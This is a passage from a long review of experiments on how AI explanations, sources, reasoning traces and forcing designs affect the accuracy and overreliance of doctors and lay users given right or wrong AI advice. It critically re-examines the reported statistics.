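*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) tested an AI whose explanations were meant to resemble a dermatologist's reasoning. Seventy-six dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions with the AI's prediction alone and with explanations added. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on melanomas and the accuracy on harmless lesions, so a doctor cannot score well by always choosing the more common diagnosis.

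The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes a third comparison, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI's prediction, and then with a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction.

| Doctors | Gain from adding an explanation to AI advice | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal and emergency medicine, X-rays | 5.66% | Yes (p = .042) |
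| Radiologists, X-rays | 3.41% | No (p = .120) |
| Dermatologists, skin lesions | 2.8 points | Yes (p = .013) |
| Neurosurgeons, brain scans | 0.8 points | No |

All four results are positive, and the largest are somewhat bigger than the pooled gain of about one point across experiments on all kinds of tasks. The prediction alone raised the neurosurgeons' accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, or about 1.3 more correct scans per person. Adding the map raised it to 88.5%, or one more correct scan for every five neurosurgeons.

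The evidence that less specialised doctors benefit more from explanations is weak, though Gaube's result is often taken to show this. The gain was significant for the less specialised doctors and not for the specialists, but a rough calculation from the p-values suggests that chance alone would produce a difference this large between the two gains about half the time. Among the dermatologists, experience had almost no correlation with how much the explanations helped (−0.08, p = .55).

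The benefit on X-rays was also found with correct advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explanations helped clinicians assess sore throats remotely, but it too tested only correct advice. Neither result therefore shows that explanations improved anyone's judgement.

The quality of the research is another problem. The review on medical imaging rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In the most rigorous of these, according to the review, 118 people compared three kinds of explanation. Counterfactuals did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants were not medical experts. In another of the eight, 97 clinicians rated explanations highly in a survey that did not test their diagnoses.

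### Brain scans with right and wrong advice

In a larger trial, published in The Lancet Digital Health in 2026, 50 radiologists and 75 novices (medical trainees and doctors from other specialties) looked for bleeding in the brain. According to the preprint *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, participants came from ten countries and read the same 50 head scans in three separate sessions, in random order: one without AI advice, one with a prediction, and one with a prediction and marks on the scan. The advice was right in 80% of cases.

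*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that, on scans where the AI was correct, advice with explanations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI (95% interval 1.49 to 2.28). A doctor who would diagnose 80% of those scans correctly alone would diagnose about 88% correctly with this help. Advice without explanations might have helped just as much, and the estimate excludes scans on which the AI was wrong.

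Yesil's figures comparing explained and plain advice are ratings of how useful participants found it. Participants rated explained advice slightly higher (p = .003), and novices particularly liked it. As in the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, a preference for explanations does not show that they improved decisions.

The preprint's title makes a different claim, that doctors lost more by rejecting right advice than by following wrong advice. This partly reflects how often the AI was right. Each doctor saw 40 scans with right advice and 10 with wrong advice. A doctor who rejected 15% of the right advice and followed half of the wrong advice would make six mistakes of the first kind and five of the second, despite being far worse at handling wrong advice. If the AI were right on only 30 of the 50 scans, the same rates would produce 4.5 mistakes of the first kind and 10 of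 the second.

A hospital with a very accurate AI may therefore have good reason to worry most about doctors who ignore it, though its doctors may still be bad at catching the AI's mistakes. Doctors took 1.8 seconds less per scan with correct explained advice than with no AI, but that difference could be due to chance (p = .07).

### Skin diagnosis by the public and by doctors

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested right and wrong AI advice on members of the public and doctors. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

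In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 photographs of marks on the skin and decided whether each mark was a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the 12. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence, and some people also saw a heatmap of the areas that had contributed to the prediction, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by the language model GPT-4V. A separate image model had made the predictions, so GPT-4V was justifying answers it had not produced.

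AI assistance raised overall accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table gives the change in percentage points for each group.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. In every row, the loss is about 1.6 or 1.7 times the gain, which suggests that the explanations mainly made people more willing to follow the AI. Xu and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, accuracy fell significantly more with written explanations than with the prediction alone (p = .035).

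Written explanations helped overall because the AI was right five times out of six. Compared with the prediction alone, they added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 points when it was wrong. If the AI had been right less than about 58% of the time, people would have done better without the explanations.

Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative each explanation was. When the AI was right, written explanations helped people more than heatmaps or similar images did, and this advantage was more noticeable among explanations the dermatologists had rated poorly. Xu and colleagues suggest that a written explanation is easy to take in and seems complete, while viewers have to work out what a heatmap means. They acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have made its tone more confident.

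The second experiment gave 153 primary care doctors a much harder task. They saw photographs of many different skin conditions and typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each case. On average, the AI was right in 79% of their cases. The doctors' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without the AI, and using it raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Their list of diagnoses included the correct condition 16.1% of the time without the AI and about 60% of the time with it.

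Doctors who saw only the prediction improved most, by 25.8 points, and those who also read a written explanation improved least, by 17.7 points. The MIT news article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) reports that clinicians did best without an explanation. This is true of the averages, but the 8.1-point difference could easily be due to chance (p = .268). The interval for that difference runs from about 21 points worse with written explanations to about 4 points better.

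Xu and colleagues also conclude that the doctors resisted wrong advice, because it barely changed their accuracy. This is hard to judge because their accuracy was already low before they saw the advice. Each doctor saw about 2.5 cases with wrong advice. If those cases were as hard as the others, the 153 doctors together would have started with only about 44 correct diagnoses in them, or about 11 for each type of explanation. Accuracy also wouldn't reveal overreliance by a doctor who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's equally wrong one.

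To check whether expertise made the difference, the researchers gave the same task to 320 medical students. They called participants "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was right, and found more of them among the students than among the doctors (p = .037). This measure has a similar weakness, because a doctor who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have an almost three-in-four chance of getting every wrong-advice case wrong, and the researchers would then count that doctor as deferential. The comparison with students suggests that experience helps, but a task on which doctors do better unaided would test this more convincingly.

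Written explanations had one benefit for doctors, whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The correlation between the two was .49 with explanations, compared with .08 without AI. A doctor who knows which diagnoses are doubtful can ask a dermatologist about those. Part of the increase may have come from the advice rather than the explanations, since doctors who are nearly always wrong without AI have few right answers to feel confident about.

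The doctors' apparent resistance also depended on when they saw the advice. Among those who read written explanations, the share of deferential doctors was 19 percentage points higher if they saw the AI's answer before giving their own. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* quotes Xu as saying that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat it as part of the evidence. Doctors who have not yet formed an opinion may respond more like less experienced people, whatever their training.

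### When experience protects people from wrong advice

Studies of AI advice without explanations give a clearer idea of how much experience can help. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

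| Radiologists | Rated correctly | Rated correctly after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists got more than twice as many of these mammograms right as the least experienced, but still got most of them wrong. All three groups did about equally well otherwise, so a hospital could not have predicted from their ordinary results who would cope best with bad advice.

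Other studies also found that expertise protects against wrong advice only partly, or not at all. In *Do as AI say*, an earlier experiment by Gaube's team, doctors at every level often failed to reject inaccurate advice, and those with less expertise in the task agreed with advice more. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, experienced and inexperienced clinicians together were right 62.5% of the time when an AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not. They felt more confident with the AI switched on, whether or not its suggestions were correct.

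However, people who give the same wrong answer as an AI would sometimes have given it anyway. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that doctors who saw the AI's wrong diagnosis gave it in 29 of 51 simulated consultations (57%). Doctors who never saw it gave the same diagnosis in 19 of 47 (40%). Some patients may be hard for both doctors and the AI to diagnose, so only the difference between these rates could reflect overreliance, and it was not statistically significant (p = .09).

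Experts can also make mistakes by trusting themselves too much. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors looked for signs of disease in the gullet. In 16% of cases, they disregarded correct advice and made a wrong diagnosis. Experts were less likely than non-experts to correct a mistake after good advice, and more likely to change a right diagnosis to a wrong one despite correct advice from the AI.

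It is much less clear whether explanations add to the protection that experience gives. The title of *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* states the result of a series of experiments on hiring decisions, with both novices and more experienced participants. In hiring, as in lending and screening ideas, an expert can rarely look up the right answer. The experts at MIT Solve were no better protected than the students on such questions, whereas the very experienced radiologists could at least compare a wrong suggestion with what they saw in the image.

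The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* does cite a study in which explanations improved clinicians' overall performance, counting both the right recommendations they accepted and the wrong ones they rejected. But that total can rise without better judgement, as it did in the used-car experiment. The review also lists this study among those that showed signs of overreliance or related biases.

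An average can also hide large differences between professionals. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, found that clinicians who used an explainable AI to estimate the age of a pregnancy from images varied in how much they trusted the AI, how much they relied on it and how well they performed with it. A hospital that wants to know whether explanations help its own doctors would have to test those doctors on cases with known answers, including some that the AI gets wrong.

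## What happens when a language model explains itself in words?

In most of the studies so far, designers had to add the explanations, as coloured bars, heatmaps or written reasons. A language model usually supplies its own, answering a factual question and then adding supporting details. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) attribute this partly to training, since developers tune the models to people's preferences and people tend to prefer longer answers. The text is usually fluent even when the answer is wrong.

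A language model's explanation may be a reasoning trace, a summary of one, or an argument that the model writes after reaching an answer. A trace about the loan applicant might run to several pages, change direction twice and then recommend rejection, while a summary might cut this to four lines. DeepSeek-R1 shows the whole trace. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seem to be summaries, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026).

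These texts are not necessarily faithful, but many users assume that they are. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Nine thought its responses included an at least partly faithful account of how it had reached the answer. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected the idea.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues then ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 people each answered eight questions with help from an AI called Theta, which answered four of them correctly. The questions came from children's books of surprising facts, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. In a pilot study, fewer than half of the participants had answered each one correctly. Each of Theta's answers came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

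The researchers told ChatGPT whether to argue for the right answer or the wrong one, so its explanations were justifications. The last column of the table averages people's accuracy when the advice was right and when it was wrong.

| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
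| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree more with the model's answers, whether right or wrong. People also rated the justifications for wrong and right answers about equally (5.51 and 5.52 on a seven-point scale). For right answers without sources, adding an explanation reduced the share of people who said they would probably ask a follow-up question, from 71% to 28%.

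Sources raised people's agreement with right answers and lowered their agreement with wrong ones (p = .002 for the difference between the two effects). Few explanations in earlier experiments had done both. People can check an answer against a source, as they can check the answer to a maze against a highlighted path.

Adding an explanation to the sources raised people's agreement with the AI's right answers by 6.5 percentage points and with its wrong answers by 8.7. By these figures, adding an explanation improves people's scores if the AI is right more than about 57% of the time and lowers them if it is right less often. If the AI were right 90% of the time, people would score about 74% with both sources and an explanation, and 69% with sources alone.

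Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. When the AI was wrong, those who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not, though people who click may be more careful anyway. Even after clicking, people accepted 63% of the wrong answers. The links were all real and mostly accurate, which is not true of every chatbot's links.

Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. The researchers had not added the contradictions deliberately, and they appeared on only three questions, which may have been easier to get right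 for other reasons.

### When a source seems to support a wrong answer

Sources are a less reliable safeguard when readers misjudge what the sources support. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology doctors to answer 16 questions each, first alone and then with an AI's answer and its citations. The doctors also judged whether each source supported the AI's answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was right.

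Participants' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the AI's help. They corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. When they disagreed with the AI, their response depended heavily on what they thought of the sources.

| Doctor's view of the sources | Switched to right advice | Kept a right answer despite wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None supports the AI's answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
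| At least one supports it | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

Doctors had good reason to take support from a source seriously. When most of the doctors who rated a question thought at least one source supported the AI's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. But in the few cases where a source seemed to support a wrong answer, doctors abandoned a right answer 15 times out of 23.

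These figures do not show that the citations changed the doctors' minds, because every doctor saw citations, and a doctor who already found the AI's answer convincing may have read the sources more generously. The experiment by Kim and colleagues is better evidence of cause and effect because they varied whether sources appeared.

Sources can also affect trust without affecting reliance. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) reports that people rated chatbot answers as more trustworthy when they came with citations. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used an interface that linked each claim in an AI's answer to its evidence. They trusted the AI less than with an ordinary interface (p = .015), but their reliance on the AI did not differ significantly. Several edited the AI's text very little because they were short of time, so they may have noticed its weaknesses without acting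 on them.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) compared explanations with passages retrieved from reference texts as aids to fact-checking. People were overconfident when they were wrong, with average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. They were more confident with retrieved passages than with explanations, whether they were right or wrong. Kim and colleagues note that the study had only 16 people per group.

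### Longer explanations make people more confident

A language model calculates a probability for each possible answer, but chatbots rarely show these probabilities. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how much of this information users get from the model's written explanation. Across their experiments, 301 people each read 40 questions with an AI's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The AIs were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, which are all old models now.

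In randomly chosen pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' own probabilities were higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. People who had read the models' usual explanations rated the right answer as more likely to be correct only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

On the multiple-choice questions, people also thought the AI was right more often than it was. Steyvers and colleagues chose many questions on which the models were unsure, so GPT-3.5 was right about 55% of the time and PaLM 2 about 50%. Anyone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have overestimated both models, with or without an explanation.

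Their second experiment gives better evidence about explanations because it varied how long they were. Some answers came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one, and some with only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." Longer explanations made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People rated a right answer as more likely to be correct than a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the bare statement.

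People were less confident when the AI wrote that it was not sure. To see what would happen if the wording matched the probability the model gave its answer, the researchers kept only the cases where it did, such as a hesitant explanation of a low-probability answer. In these cases, people's confidence was closer to the AI's real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

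But participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the AI's answer would have been right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful improves a decision only when people can find a better answer or ask someone who can.

### When the person knows something the AI does not

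A loan officer may know that an applicant's employer closed last week, which is a good reason to overrule an AI that has only the file. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether people still use knowledge the AI lacks after reading its reasoning. In the preregistered experiment, 752 people played hiring managers. They studied ten past decisions, then predicted whether each of 40 new candidates should be hired, earning 7.5 cents for each correct decision.

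For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both had ratings of education and experience. For the other 20, participants also had a rating of how well the candidate's personality fitted the job, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it. This rating carried more weight than either of the others, and with it people could predict more accurately than the AI.

Participants always decided alone before seeing the AI's recommendation. One group saw only the recommendation. The other groups also watched the AI's reasoning appear word by word, either in a long version with three lines of argument or in a brief version with just the first. The researchers produced both versions by tidying up the raw reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

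| Reasoning shown | Agreed with AI, same information | Agreed with AI, extra rating | Accuracy gain from the extra rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

People used their extra knowledge in every group, but it improved their accuracy less when they saw the AI's reasoning (p = .042 for brief reasoning and p = .002 for extensive). The difference was two or three correct decisions in every 100. Part of it may have arisen because reasoning had already made people slightly more accurate on the first 20 candidates, leaving less room to improve. But that would not explain why people who saw reasoning agreed with the AI about four percentage points more often once they had the extra rating.

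The reasoning could not have justified this extra agreement, because the AI had no information about personality. Chen and colleagues suggest that the reasoning made the AI seem more capable in general. Brief reasoning had about as much effect as extensive reasoning. However, the participants had only just learnt about the personality rating, and a manager with years of interviewing experience might be less willing to set such knowledge aside.

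People's confidence in their own answers seems to affect whether they follow a language model's advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports several experiments in which a model tried to change people's answers. People who were unsure of their answer followed a consistently unhelpful model 61% of the time. The rate fell to 21%, not significantly above chance, only when people were initially very confident and also received feedback showing that the model was unhelpful.

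### Do reasoning traces inform people or only persuade them?

Palod and colleagues compared traces, summaries and arguments directly. They recruited high-school graduates to judge whether an AI had correctly answered mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

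The study had five groups of 25 people. The first saw only DeepSeek-R1's answer. The second also saw its full reasoning trace, the third also saw a summary of the trace, and the fourth also saw an argument for the answer that another model had written afterwards. The fifth saw arguments both for and against the answer.

The researchers conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their own figures allow a test of this. They report how often people accepted right answers and how often their judgements were correct. Because half of the answers were wrong, the rate of accepting wrong answers follows:

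Accepted wrong answers = accepted right answers + 100% − 2 × accuracy

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53.3% | 53.8% |
| Summary of trace | 64.6% | 52.2% | 56.2% |
| Argument for | 75.0% | 58.4% | 58.3% |
| Full trace | 76.0% | 55.2% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only two, though a separate table in the paper shows acceptance of wrong answers falling slightly, from 54.2% without a trace to 54.0% with one. If traces merely persuaded people, both rates should have risen by similar amounts. People who saw traces were exactly as accurate as people who saw arguments on both sides.

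Palod and colleagues measure "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. They write that traces and arguments significantly increased it, but it was highest, at 47.3%, in the group that saw no explanation. In the other groups it was between 40.9% and 43.9%. They attribute the high figure to that group's limited knowledge of the subjects, but they assigned people to groups at random, so the other groups should have known just as little.

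The evidence is too weak to conclude that traces inform people. Each group made only about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. A rough calculation that treats these judgements as independent suggests that chance alone would seldom produce the rise in accepting right answers (p of about .02). But chance could easily explain the improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones (p of about .17), as well as the improvement with arguments on both sides.

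People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments for and against, about eight points less often than with traces, but they also accepted right answers about eight points less often. Which works better would depend on how often the AI is right. If it were right 80% of the time, these rates would give an accuracy of about 70% with traces and 65% with arguments on both sides. If it were right 30% of the time, accuracy would be about 54% with traces and 58% with arguments on both sides. A bank that fears bad loans more than lost customers might want its officers to see both sides even if that lowered their overall accuracy.

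People said that the trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 56.5% of cases. They said the same of the one-sided arguments in 83.0% of cases, although a different model had written those arguments without access to that process. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged correctly 55.8% of the time. When they did not, they accepted the answer 35.6% of the time and judged correctly 66.7% of the time. An unconvincing trace may therefore have been a useful warning, perhaps because the model was more likely to write one for problems it could not easily solve.

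### Traces and summaries on law-school questions

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger preregistered trial. They gave 559 people ten reasoning questions like those in the US law-school admission test. Participants had to consult a chatbot about every question and could ask it as much as they liked. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, another saw a summary of its reasoning with each answer, and a third saw the full reasoning trace before each answer. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right five times out of ten.

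| What people saw | Correct out of 10 | Own estimate | Trust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 3.61 |
| Summary and answer | 6.11 | 8.07 | 3.83 |
| Full trace, then answer | 5.46 | 7.91 | 3.80 |

Reasoning summaries increased trust without improving scores. This is the study's least confounded result, because the group that saw summaries and the group that saw only answers both used GPT-5. Palod and colleagues also found that summaries made little difference to accuracy, raising it by 2.4 points. Users of the major commercial chatbots are most likely to see reasoning in this form.

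People who saw full traces did significantly worse than the other groups, but the traces may not have been the cause. GPT-5's full trace is hidden, so this group used a different model, gpt-oss-20b. The two models scored the same on the ten questions, but one may have been better at answering follow-up questions. People in this group also saw the AI's answer only if they pressed a button.

All three groups thought they had got about eight questions right. Those who saw full traces overestimated their scores most, by 2.44 questions, but only because they had scored lower. In every group, people's estimates were almost uncorrelated with their actual scores. People were slightly more confident about their right answers than their wrong ones, by five to seven points on a 100-point scale, and neither traces nor summaries detectably changed this gap. Their confidence would therefore have been little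 help in deciding which answers to have checked.

### Flawed reasoning and a confident tone

In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave 68 people six factual questions, along with an AI's answers and step-by-step reasons. Some of the reasons contained a deliberate error. In one example, the AI correctly answers that Miami is not on the American West Coast, but its reasons begin by placing the city in California.

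People accepted 94% of the answers with correct reasons and 86% of the answers with flawed reasons. Rejecting the answer in the Miami example because of the flaw would be underreliance. A single sentence about the AI's certainty had a slightly larger effect. People accepted 96% of the answers when the AI added that it was confident in its reasoning, 91% when it added nothing and 84% when it expressed doubt. Whether the reasons appeared at once, after a delay or only on request made no significant difference.

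Whether people notice a flaw depends on its type. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one picture each, with a description of a social situation and an AI's step-by-step judgement of whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers removed an important step from some explanations and added a contradiction or an invented detail to others. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained an error.

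| Explanation | Reported an error | Agreed with the judgement (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4.21 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 |

Readers can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences and an invented detail by looking at the picture, but to notice a missing step, they have to work out what should be there. An explanation of the loan decision that omits the applicant's new, better job would contain nothing false for the officer to catch. Park and colleagues also found that missing steps were the most common error in the ordinary reasoning of six AI models.

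When the AI used phrases such as "without doubt", the odds that people reported an error fell by about 39%, although their agreement with the AI and their trust in it did not increase. If half of readers would report an error in neutral wording, about 38% would report it in confident wording. The study asked everyone directly about errors, so people may notice fewer in everyday use.

People who agreed with the AI's judgement were less likely to report an error (r = −.29). Park and colleagues suggest that people examine reasoning less closely when they like the conclusion. Finding an error could also have led people to disagree, since participants answered the question about errors first.

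### Advice that has no right answer

Researchers usually cannot call advice on moral and personal questions right or wrong, so they cannot measure overreliance as they do in lending or medicine. They can still test whether the advice changes people's judgements and whether the reasons given for it matter. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) gave people ChatGPT's advice on a moral dilemma, either with an argument or without one. The advice influenced their judgements, with no significant difference between the two versions. The researchers conclude that people follow such advice because dilemmas are hard and any advice offers a way to escape them, not because the chatbot argues well.

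*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* reports an experiment on whether people care if an AI shares their reasons. 121 people completed a questionnaire about their values. They then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work, with replies from three AI advisers. For someone who values caring for others above achievement, the advisers would reply as follows.

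| Adviser shares the person's | Example reply | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Go, because being there shows you care | 31% |
| Decision only | Go, because it will help your reputation | 29% |
| Reasons only | Stay at home, because friendship lasts better if you don't overextend yourself | 40% |

Participants most often said they would want to ask the adviser that shared their reasons but recommended a different decision. The researchers take this as a sign that people may value a different recommendation when it appeals to what they care about. But this was the only adviser that recommended staying at home, so anyone who simply wanted to hear the case for staying had to choose it, while those who wanted to hear the case for going to the party were divided between the other two. In total, 60% of choices went to an adviser that recommended the decision the person's values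 favoured.

The more informative comparison is between the two advisers that recommended the same decision. People chose them almost equally often (p = .54), although only one shared their reasons. The experiment had no adviser that recommended staying at home for reasons the person did not share, so it cannot show whether reasons matter more when the advice is unexpected.

Participants then considered using the same advisers for new tasks, and this time they could refuse. They rejected every adviser in 12% of cases when they would only consult one, and in 38% when it would act on their behalf in the same situations. They also no longer preferred the adviser that shared only their reasons. They had not seen any of the advisers handle the new tasks, so they had to judge from the earlier replies whether to let one answer an apology or choose between job candidates.

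## Can explanations be presented so that people rely on them more wisely?

A loan officer could read the AI's reasons before forming an opinion, after forming one, or without seeing a recommendation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* divides most attempts to reduce overreliance into designs that get people to consider the evidence themselves and designs that show how certain the AI is. Researchers have tested both, and some have removed the recommendation.

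### Making people think before they accept

Doctors sometimes use checklists, or pause to rule out another diagnosis, to avoid settling on the first idea that comes to mind. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied them to AI advice, hoping people would examine the AI's explanations more carefully.

In their experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they were asked to remove the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with one that was similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates, choosing each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI gave suggestions that were right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. Its explanation listed four replacements, with how much each would reduce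 carbohydrates and how similar its flavour was.

With the ordinary designs, the suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. With the forcing designs, people had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. Results did not differ significantly among these three designs, so the table combines them. It covers only the choice of which ingredient to remove.

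| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think reduced overreliance (p = .003), but when the AI was wrong, people would still have done much better without it. On the complete task, which required both choices to be right, people followed wrong advice slightly less often (30% fell to 26%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

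Overall accuracy did not improve either. The AI was wrong about three of every 12 meals, so the figures imply that accuracy on the other nine fell from about 72% to 67%. By the same arithmetic, forcing would raise overall accuracy if the AI were right less than about 79% of the time and lower it if the AI were right more often. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, forcing would lead people to give two or three fewer correct answers in every 100.

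Participants found the forcing designs more complex. On average they also trusted and liked them slightly less, though not significantly. Buçinca and colleagues base the trade-off they emphasise on correlations. The more people liked and trusted the system they used, the worse they did when it was wrong. Part of this may be because people who catch an AI's mistakes have a reason to like it less.

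The team also divided participants by how much they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition. Among those who enjoy it more, the forcing designs cut the rate of following wrong advice from 77% to 57%. Among the others, the rate fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. The group with the larger drop also liked and trusted the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones. However, the share of correct ingredient choices when the AI was wrong rose by 21 percentage points in one group and 17 in the other, and the paper reports no direct test of whether the groups benefited differently.

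Every AI design in this experiment included an explanation, so the results don't show whether people used the explanations better or whether the pause alone would have been enough.

### Later tests of forcing

Deciding first can make people too reluctant to change their minds. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants were 37.0% accurate when they answered alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they apparently rejected a lot of good advice. The explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. Judging from the reported statistics, only about 27 people took part.

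Experts may be especially reluctant to use AI advice after making their own judgment. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes studies in which radiologists who judged X-rays before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to use it, even though the AI was more accurate. An experienced loan officer who decides first could similarly go from relying on the AI too much to relying on it too little.

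Forcing does not always reduce the AI's influence, either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 people on predicting violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

The kind of question people consider before reviewing AI output may also affect how much they rely on it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants answered questions about the plan's unstated assumptions, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental effort. Combining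 the two exercises was no better than asking about assumptions alone and may have been worse. Users nevertheless thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so a company that chose a design by asking its staff would probably pick the less effective one.

### Showing how likely the advice is to be right

An AI's confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right. About 80% of the recommendations it makes with 80% confidence should be correct.

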